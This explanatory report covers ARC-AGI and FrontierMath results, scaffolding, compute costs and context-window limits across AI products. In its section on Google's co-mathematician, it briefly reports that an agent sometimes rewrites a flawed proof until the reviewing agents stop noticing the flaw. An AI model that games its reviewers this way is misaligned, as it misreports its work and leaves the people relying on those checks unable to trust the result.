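ARC-AGI is a family of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The solver gets two attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the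 public puzzles. Language models did far worse for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

On 20 December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize, which maintains the ARC-AGI benchmark, presented results for an unreleased OpenAI model at an event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI called the model o3, but it is now known as o3-preview to distinguish it from the o3 that later went on sale. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize tested the model on 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it does not publish. OpenAI chose the two levels of computation for the tests, 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

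| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

According to ARC Prize, the larger o3 run used roughly 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. On the semi-private puzzles, both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, which confirms that OpenAI changed the number of attempts but not their length. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle and the smaller one 1.3, or about eleven times as long for 172 times the work, as one would expect if the attempts mostly ran in parallel. On the public puzzles, the larger run used only about half as many tokens per attempt as the smaller one, so the semi-private results are better evidence, even though they cover fewer puzzles.

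Failures on the semi-private puzzles fell from 24.3% to 12.5% with 172 times as much computation. That is about 7.4 doublings, so the score rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. Failures on the public puzzles also roughly halved, from 17.2% to 8.5%. If each halving takes another 172-fold increase, halving the semi-private failures again would take about 175,000 attempts per puzzle, though this extrapolates from only two points.

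With a perfect checker and independent attempts, 1,024 tries would solve about 95% of puzzles that the model gets right only three times in a thousand. So for the puzzles that o3-preview still missed, either it almost never produced the correct grid or it produced the grid and the system failed to choose it. The published scores don't show which happened. OpenAI did not disclose how it turned 1,024 samples into an answer, and Chollet could only guess that a second model evaluated the candidates. He pointed out that a rule written as a computer program can be tested by running it on the example grids, but a rule written in ordinary language needs another model to assess it, and that model can be wrong.

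ARC Prize noted that the largest run failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, even though people find those puzzles straightforward. It asked outside researchers to work out why.

### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost of these runs using another model's price. The estimates have since changed by a factor of ten and then changed back, although nobody ran the tests again.

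Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the first published figure, $6,677 for the 6-sample run on all 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the large runs at the time, but at the same price a semi-private puzzle would have cost about $3,400 with 1,024 samples. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* later reported that estimate. In March 2025, ARC Prize decided that the price of OpenAI's much more expensive o1-pro was a better guide, which raised the estimates tenfold. Gülen's (2025) *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* put the new estimate at close to $30,000 a puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. Its current figures are $26 a puzzle with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024.

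One row of ARC Prize's results appears to have missed the last price update. It lists the 6-sample run at $167 per public puzzle, which matches the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $22. Token counts never changed, so they are a better way to compare old articles about o3. Comparing dollar figures requires knowing which price each writer used.

ARC Prize's public leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it listed o3's 75.7% score but not its 87.5% score. The rule makes sense for a contest about efficiency, but it means the leaderboard may leave out a model's strongest configuration.

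### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within days. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. If o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%.

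At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few to score. It failed to respond or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of its answers right, but that is not a fair estimate of what it could do at high effort. The first answers to arrive were more accurate than later ones, and weaker settings also tended to fail the puzzles it left unanswered. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, but this is no better an estimate because it mostly measures whether the service could finish a long run.

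A reader who had seen the December announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had demonstrated an 87.5% model and sold a 53% one. ARC Prize listed five differences between the two:

- OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one in the December test.
- The released model could take images as input, while the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI indicated that the amount of computation available to the preview was not available in the product.
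- The preview's training had included 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, though it had probably met some of the puzzles indirectly because they are public.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and product use, which changed its strengths and weaknesses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller overall and had a different architecture.

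The third of these differences is one of configuration, and the others concern the weights, either directly or through what OpenAI trained them on. The 34.5 points between 87.5% and 53% therefore do not measure a gap within one model. Nobody can divide those points precisely among the differences, because ARC Prize never tested the released weights with 1,024 samples or the preview weights with one. With 6 samples, the preview already scored 22.7 points higher than the released model, so going from 6 to 1,024 samples explains at most about a third of the gap. Some of the rest may still come from extra attempts, since a customer who asked o3 a question was probably not getting six.

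The 87.5% and 75.7% scores can be compared directly because both runs used the same weights and puzzles, and both benefited from the special training data. The 11.8-point difference comes from the extra attempts and whatever method OpenAI used to choose among them. It shows how much capability could go unseen in a product limited to a handful of attempts. No customer faced this particular gap, though, because OpenAI never sold the preview in either configuration. There was similar confusion over o3's score on the FrontierMath benchmark.

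### Cheaper models catch up

Public models passed the preview's best score within a year. In the table, the preview's cost is based on the December 2025 price, and all scores are for ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | December 2025 |
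| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | by February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 | by February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | early 2026 |

The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post that gives the $44 as a presumed figure. It also lists the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49. The two Gemini scores nearly match o3-preview's, with the cheaper mode in the mid-70s and the heavier one at 87.5%, but each cost a small fraction of what the corresponding o3-preview run did.

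GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model that any paying developer could use to beat 87.5%. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement that the model was about 390 times as efficient as o3-preview had been a year earlier. That multiple depends on the borrowed price, and would have been nearly 3,000 at the o1-pro price that ARC Prize was using until the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi reports a later drop to 52 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is big enough that the choice of price hardly matters.

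Vahdati and colleagues argue that the 390-fold fall in cost "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning that GPT-5.2 Pro ran far fewer samples rather than reasoning much more efficiently. Fewer samples explain much of the lower cost but not the higher score. o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on a small budget, so it must be getting more from each attempt, either because it reasons better or because its training included more puzzles of this kind.

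The second possibility is a real concern. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. If so, the later scores overstate how far a year of progress replaced thousands of dollars of sampling on problems in general. The same doubt applies to o3-preview's score, because OpenAI trained that model on ARC puzzles too.

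Vahdati and colleagues also estimate that every tenfold increase in cost adds about 15 points. This figure comes from comparing systems that differ in much more than their budgets. Within o3-preview alone, a tenfold increase added about 5 points. A company deciding whether to offer more attempts on a model it already has should expect a gain closer to 5 points, at least on tasks like these.

Once a model is good enough, extra computation can stop helping. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2 points more than Deep Think at about a fourteenth of the cost, although a difference of two puzzles out of 100 is weak evidence.

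Outsiders could still gain a great deal from many attempts on harder puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generates many candidate answers and uses judge models to rank them. Vahdati and colleagues credit the system to Land and explain that it uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and prompts them for rules written as programs it can run. It scored 72.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% at $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

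The paper claims a larger advantage of 21.9 points, but that compares its own 76.11% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the semi-private ones. On the same puzzles, the difference is 18.7 points. The cost is also uncertain. The paper attributes the higher cost of the semi-private run to failed calls, but in the public run 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and the cost per puzzle was only $19.69.

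The system mixes three companies' models, so its score does not establish a within-model gap for any of them. Different models tend to make different mistakes, which gives the judges a better choice of answers than many samples from one model would. The score does show how much a good selection method could improve on the models already on sale at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 soon scored 68.8% at $3.64 a puzzle, about 4 points below the system. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

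## Scaffolding: the software around the model

A model by itself can only turn one piece of text into another. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, does everything else. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The same weights scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The higher-scoring run also cost less, although most scaffolds that raise a score do so partly by using more tokens.

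### What a scaffold does

ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks that Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.1, illustrates the work involved. In each task, the model gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. It may not go online or use software that recovers source code. Some of the programs are small command-line utilities, and one is the database SQLite.

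The scaffold first sends the model instructions that state the task, the rules and the available tools. With a command shell, the model can run the original program on a test input and see the output, instead of guessing from the documentation.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to put any earlier text the model needs back into its input. Rebuilding a database produces far more text than a context window can hold, so the scaffold needs storage outside the window, usually files that the model can write and search. Many scaffolds also use compaction, which shortens earlier text to save space but can lose a detail that matters later, such as why an earlier repair failed.

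Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, measured how much memory improves a model's scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The games come with no rules or stated goal, so a player has to learn by trying moves. Their baseline was an ordinary coding agent that could write its own notes. They then added a log file that recorded every move and the resulting board, along with a prompt of about 30 lines. With the same effort setting and limit of 500 moves, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average gain was 18.0 points.

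The log made little difference in games where the current board shows everything a player needs. But in a maze game with two blocks that move together, it raised the score from 34.2% to 100% in all five runs.

The model also needed a way to analyse the log. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the ordinary agent without a log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and letting it run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. Tools for writing and editing files added the final 2.9 points. With Python, the model could replay its past moves through its own simulation of the game and check whether the simulation predicted the boards it had seen.

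Scaffolds can also do this kind of checking automatically. On a programming task, the scaffold can run a set of tests and reject the work until they pass, or it can have a second copy of the model review the work. The second copy has not spent hours working from the same idea, so it may notice an error that the first one missed.

Finally, a scaffold can divide the work among several agents. Anthropic compared a single Fable 5.1 agent with two kinds of team on 166 of the ProgramBench tasks. In the first kind, five equal agents each saw the whole task, worked on their own copy of the code and messaged each other. In the second, a lead agent decided how many helpers to create and gave each one its own instructions.

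The five-agent team passed 60% of the hidden tests in half the time the single agent needed. The lead agent with helpers was faster than the single agent by a smaller margin, and it finished with the highest score of the three. Both teams used more tokens and cost more than the single agent at a given score, so the extra money buys speed and, with enough helpers, slightly better final work. The times are estimated from token counts, which excludes delays from busy servers.

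### Chat windows, coding agents and research systems

A chat window, a coding agent and a research system can all run on the same weights. In a chat window, the user does much of the scaffold's work by deciding what to paste in, noticing mistakes and remembering what has already failed. A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex works inside the user's project, runs its own tests and can work for hours. A research system adds planners, reviewers and specialised search tools, and may work on one question for days.

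Scaffolding can make a large difference even when it only gives the model a computer to work on. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the image and 86.2% when it also had a cropping tool and a place to run code. Anthropic found that using code to crop and examine images was often much cheaper than having the model think for longer.

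Tools don't always help. On a test of questions about professional PDF documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. The format of the input can matter more. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins, the data company Databricks measured Claude Fable 5 at 57.9% when it had to read the pages as images. Anthropic measured Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the same model, at 67.1% when it was given the text of the pages.

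A consumer app can also do as well as a researcher's scaffold. FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems both in the ChatGPT web app, where it could search the web and run code, and in Epoch's own scaffold, though not exactly the same problems. When that scaffold timed out with GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's staff entered the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, and the model scored 31%, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

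### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google's research system did much better than its underlying model on the same benchmark. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes the system as a scaffold built mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training. The user agrees on goals with a coordinating agent, which sets up a separate line of work for each goal. Each line of work has its own coordinator, which can call on agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The agents share files and message each other.

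The system enforces its checks in software, so an agent can't complete a task just by saying it is done. Code has to pass its tests and satisfy a reviewing agent, and every reviewer has to approve a report before the system marks it complete. An agent that gets stuck can pass the problem to the main coordinator, which may ask the user for help.

Epoch tested the system on 48 Tier 4 problems in May 2026, with no human help beyond the question. It solved 23 of them, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19% in Epoch's usual scaffold. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and failed on two that others had solved.

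The scaffolds behind the 29-point difference also allowed very different amounts of computation. Epoch's limits the tokens a model can use on each problem, while Google's had no limit on tokens or model calls and could run for 48 hours. Google's proof-writing agents could also use Gemini Deep Think, the heavier reasoning mode. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Google's system probably cost more than earlier entries. On 12 other FrontierMath problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the token budget tenfold added about 12 points with a very simple scaffold. That suggests a larger token budget alone could explain a good part of the gain, but nobody has run Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's budget and without Google's scaffold.

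Individual problems give better evidence that the scaffold itself helped. One question about geometric tilings was much easier once translated into a logic puzzle that standard software can solve. The co-mathematician made this translation, which required several adaptations, files to keep them in and time to test them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, running without the system, tried to solve the question by theory alone and failed.

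Checking has limits too. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that can't repair a flawed argument will sometimes keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. They consider this rare, but people also find the resulting argument hard to check. A rejected proof can still be useful. The mathematician Marc Lackenby read one that a reviewing agent had turned down, saw how to fill the gap and used it to settle an open question in group theory.

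The 48% score comes from an older version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, so the two scores can't be compared.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-3 score is not simply the share of games a model finishes. If people typically need *h* moves to complete a level and the model takes *a* moves, the level earns

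score = min((h / a)², 1.15).

A model that takes twice as many moves as people do earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, a model that finishes only the first level scores less than 5%.

The dispute over scaffolds began before Astra. ARC Prize uses a deliberately plain scaffold so that every company's model faces the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this scaffold handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

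OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and using compaction where ARC Prize had deleted old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize itself tested Astra with both approaches, on games it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's API to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each effort level and the cost of the whole run.

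| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The scaffold changed the score by 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high. Across effort levels, scores spanned 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at max effort.

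A model with reasoning switched off has little private reasoning to preserve, so most of its 61-point gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The strange result at low effort in the Standard harness may have a related cause. With reasoning off, Astra has to work through the problem in visible text, which it can carry forward as notes, but at low effort some of that work becomes private and the scaffold discards it.

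On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. With the Provider Adapter, Astra could remember what it had learned instead of having to work it out again.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both, and it does not claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence.

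OpenAI argues that scores from the plain scaffold mostly reflect a bad choice of settings. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and summarise long conversations, and it runs ChatGPT and Codex that way. Its launch announcement for Astra listed only the 99.9% score. A footnote said that the two changed settings better match real use and don't specifically target the benchmark.

OpenAI has the better argument about what customers get. Someone who uses Astra in Codex doesn't lose the model's reasoning after every step, so 62.7% would understate the product. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But OpenAI also sells assembled systems, and the article notes that any developer can use the same API features. The customers most likely to get the weaker performance are developers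 who write their own loop and discard the reasoning.

OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, though the two lower scores came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Outsiders with the same models

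Opus 5 could also do much better than its official score. NVIDIA connected it to AVO, a general-purpose agent that the company had first used to speed up software for its own chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of what the agent has tried, and a supervising component suggests a new direction when it detects unproductive repetition. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

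Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with Opus 5 and a scaffold whose code anyone can download. The scaffold uses the log file from PRO-LONG and a few basic tools. Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 734 small programs to analyse what it had seen.

ARC Prize measured Opus 5 at 30.16%, but the gap of about 70 points isn't a clean measure of what a scaffold adds. ARC Prize ran the model at high effort, while NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting and warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The outside teams also played the public games, which were released before the model and could have been in its training data. Those games seem somewhat easier too, since Sol scored 13.3% on them in the Standard harness and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. These differences probably don't account for most of the gap, but measuring the scaffold's contribution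 exactly would require a test on the unpublished games.

The start-up Poetiq did something similar with the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its system prompts a model to write a program that solves the puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that Poetiq had scored 75% with GPT-5.2 at its xhigh effort setting, for less than $8 a puzzle. Poetiq had not given the model any extra training.

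GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% by itself at the same effort, for about $1.90 a puzzle. Poetiq's system could therefore have cost up to four times as much, and some of its gain came from the extra attempts. Poetiq measured the 75% itself on public puzzles, whereas the 52.9% comes from the semi-private set. Another outside system lost about 3 points when moved from the public puzzles to the semi-private ones. If Poetiq's lost a similar amount, the gain would still be close to 20 points.

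Poetiq said that xhigh effort was probably cheaper per puzzle than high, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

ARC Prize has verified an earlier version of the system, which it lists as a refinement of Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that this version scored 54% on the semi-private puzzles at $30.57 each, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16. A small company had therefore used Google's model to beat Google's premium mode at less than half the cost.

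### Whether a missing scaffold is withheld

Anyone with an API account, some programming skill and a budget can get most of what a scaffold adds. Developers can turn on the two settings that helped Astra and copy the log file that helped GPT-5.5. Elaborate scaffolds aren't always much better. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with WorldModeler, a rival scaffold that has a 600-line prompt and two helper agents. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1% to PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but it used 5.8 times as many tokens after adjusting for price.

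Ordinary customers can also buy some of the scaffolds that companies use for their own tests. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 using Claude Code, which it sells to the public. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists a score of 51.8%, also with Claude Code. Anthropic found that scores on this version of the test depend less on the choice of scaffold than scores on earlier versions did, so the two results might not match as closely on other work.

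When an outsider widens the within-model gap by finding a better scaffold, it would be odd to call that gap withholding, because the company that made the model may have been as unaware of the improvement as its customers. OpenAI had to study Sol's failed games to understand why the score was so low, and it said that generic scaffolds had caused the same kind of surprise before.

The case is stronger when a company has built something useful and kept it to a few people. Google has given the AI co-mathematician to only a small number of mathematicians, though it says it hopes to offer broader access through future products. The underlying models are commercially available, so a determined group could build its own version, but it would have to replace Google's literature search tool and its system for running code on many cloud machines, and work out the review rules by trial and error.

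Outside developers also have less control over the model. Because OpenAI's API hides the model's private reasoning, an outsider's scaffold can't search old reasoning or copy the useful parts into a log. OpenAI knows how it trained the model to use its reasoning and tools, so it can design Codex to match.

People who only use a chat app have the least control over the scaffold. They can't change how the app stores its history or add a reviewer, though they can do some of the work themselves by keeping notes and starting a second conversation to check the first. A weak scaffold affects them the same way whether the company held back a better one or never built it.

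Even in a coding agent, the best scaffold may be off by default. When OpenAI released Astra, it added a feature to Codex that let the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a session, including for details its notes had missed. The feature resembles the log in PRO-LONG. At launch, users had to turn the feature on in a configuration file, and OpenAI said it would become the default for Astra within weeks.

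## Context windows in products and in research

Scaffolds need notes and logs partly because the context window is limited, and the limit can be several times larger in one product than in another that runs the same model. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of up to 1 million tokens in Claude Code, 500,000 in the chat app and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks. Companies have a good reason to keep windows short, because every token takes up scarce memory while the model works.

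### What a long window costs

In each of its layers, a model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To write the next token, it compares the latest token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it uses. This mechanism is called attention. The earlier keys and values stay the same, so the server keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them for each new token.

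Each layer makes several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. In some designs, several heads share one set of keys and values to save space, and the number of sets that the server has to store is the number of key-value heads. The memory required is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number.

The 2 covers the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each of them contains.

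A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of key-value cache per token, or about 328 KB. That is roughly 80,000 times the size of the text the token represents. A conversation of 32,000 tokens needs 10.5 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 328 GB.

Suppose a server has 1,000 GB of fast memory free after loading the model's weights. It can hold 95 conversations of 32,000 tokens at once, but only three of a million tokens. The company spreads the cost of the server over the conversations it handles at the same time, so a million-token conversation costs about 30 times as much to host as a 32,000-token one.

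A high limit costs the company nothing until somebody uses it, because memory use depends on how much text a conversation contains. Engineers can also halve the memory needed by storing each number in one byte instead of two, with some loss of precision. A server can free memory by moving an idle chat's keys and values to slower storage until the user replies.

Computation grows faster than memory as the input gets longer. The model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input quadruples the attention work, as press coverage reposted by SoylentNews explains. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, a user who fills the largest windows can wait more than two minutes for an answer to begin.

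API prices reflect some of this cost. If a developer pays OpenAI to store a 900,000-token prompt for reuse, processing it with Astra the first time costs $22.50, and each later question about the same text costs about $1.80, excluding answers. Google AI Pro, a subscription that includes a 1-million-token window, costs $19.99 a month, according to 9to5Google. Google's costs differ from OpenAI's prices, but Google can presumably afford this offer only because few subscribers fill the window.

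The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported that the model launched in February 2026 with an input price of $5 per million tokens, or $10 for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens. AI Central notes that Anthropic dropped the surcharge on 13 March, which cut the input price of a 900,000-token prompt from $9 to $4.50.

### From research demonstrations to free plans

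Google gave the best-known demonstration of a very long window in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reported that when it hid a short fact in up to 10 million tokens of text, the model found it more than 99% of the time. Most customers then had a window of 128,000 tokens, and a small group of testers had 1 million. The test was fairly easy, because the hidden fact stood out from the surrounding text and the model only had to repeat it. Google has not published the model's dimensions, but with those in the example above, a conversation of 10 million tokens would need 3,277 GB of memory, which is more than three servers.

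Other companies have since claimed windows of similar size. Meta advertised 10 million tokens for its open model Llama 4 Scout, though AI Central says independent testing suggests that the model's recall weakens past 1 million. Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, announced a 12-million-token window in May 2026 and reported 92.1% accuracy in finding hidden facts at that length. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the company's next model, which has a 4-million-token window.

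Subquadratic uses sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons between tokens. The company's own measurements, all at 4 million tokens, are that this takes 575 times less computation per attention layer than the usual method and that answers begin after a median of 45 seconds. It also reports a score of 92.6% at that length on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information. Its comparison table shows its model, Savant, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on programming, financial and science tests, so customers who choose Savant for its window give up some general ability.

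The largest AI companies now offer developers context windows of about 1 million tokens. The table compares these limits with those of their consumer plans. The last column shows how much memory each full window would take in the 80-layer example, because the figures for the real models are not public.

| Product or test | Window (tokens) | Memory in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, research test (2024) | 10,000,000 | 3,277 GB |
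| GPT-6 Astra, API | 1,050,000 | 344 GB |
| Gemini 4 models, API | 1,048,576 | 344 GB |
| Claude Fable 5.2, paid plans | 1,000,000 | 328 GB |
| Gemini app, AI Pro and Ultra plans | 1,000,000 | 328 GB |
| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning models | 400,000 | 131 GB |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise, reasoning models | 256,000 | 84 GB |
| Gemini app, Deep Think | 192,000 | 63 GB |
| ChatGPT Pro and Enterprise, instant models | 128,000 | 42 GB |
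| Gemini app, AI Plus plan | 128,000 | 42 GB |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Business, instant models | 54,000 | 18 GB |
| Gemini app, free | 32,000 | 10 GB |
| ChatGPT Free, instant models | 27,000 | 9 GB |

The ChatGPT limits are the ones OpenAI had in September 2026, as recorded in AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026). The Gemini app's limits come from Google, and a guide by AI Toolbox (2026) shows that the main ones still applied in November.

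The biggest drop in context window size is between the API and the free plans. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Free and Go accounts are moving to GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts 1,050,000 tokens through the API. If the September limit still applies, free users get about 1/39 of that window. The free Gemini app's window is about 1/33 the size of the API's.

Users can't fill the whole window with their own text. It also has to hold the system instructions, any saved memories, the model's reasoning and its answer. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed an input limit of about 12 pages for the Free plan, when the plan's total was already 27,000 tokens. By Google's conversion of 1,500 pages to a million tokens, 12 pages is about 8,000 tokens, less than a third of the total.

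Reasoning modes reserve even more of the window for the model's output. OpenAI split GPT-5.5 Thinking's 256,000-token window equally between input and output, so a Plus subscriber could supply at most 128,000 tokens. Pro subscribers could supply 272,000. A developer can send Astra 922,000.

The differences are smaller in Anthropic's paid plans. Subscribers get a context window of 1 million tokens with Fable 5.2 in chat, Claude Code and Cowork. With the older Fable 5, they get 500,000 tokens in chat and 1 million in Claude Code.

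Some users doubt that they get the advertised window. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reported a claim that the Gemini app accepts a very large file but then keeps only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation in context. Other users said that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, offered the full window. Google had not responded when the article appeared, and nobody had confirmed the figure. Users could also see the same forgetting if the model had all the text in its window but used it badly.

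### What an app does with the overflow

When a conversation gets too long, an app may cut the oldest messages. This takes little computation and does little harm if the conversation has moved on. But a user who gave an important instruction at the start may find that the model no longer follows it, with no sign of why.

With a large set of documents, an app may use retrieval instead. It splits the documents into passages, scores each passage by how closely it matches the user's question and puts only the best matches into the window. Anthropic uses retrieval in Claude's projects, which let users keep files for repeated questions. Retrieval works well for questions like "What notice period does the Leeds lease require?", because one passage contains the answer. It works badly for "Which of these 40 leases has no break clause?", because a lease without the clause has no passage to match. It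 can also miss a contradiction between two clauses that use different words.

Compaction keeps some trace of everything but loses detail. On paid Claude plans, the app summarises earlier messages as a conversation approaches the limit, if the user has turned on code execution. It also keeps the full chat history, so the model can look up details the summary left out. Conversations that are summarised use more of the subscriber's allowance.

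Google doesn't explain how the Gemini app handles content that exceeds the context window. It warns that answers may then ignore some of the content or miss connections between details in different places.

### Accuracy over long inputs

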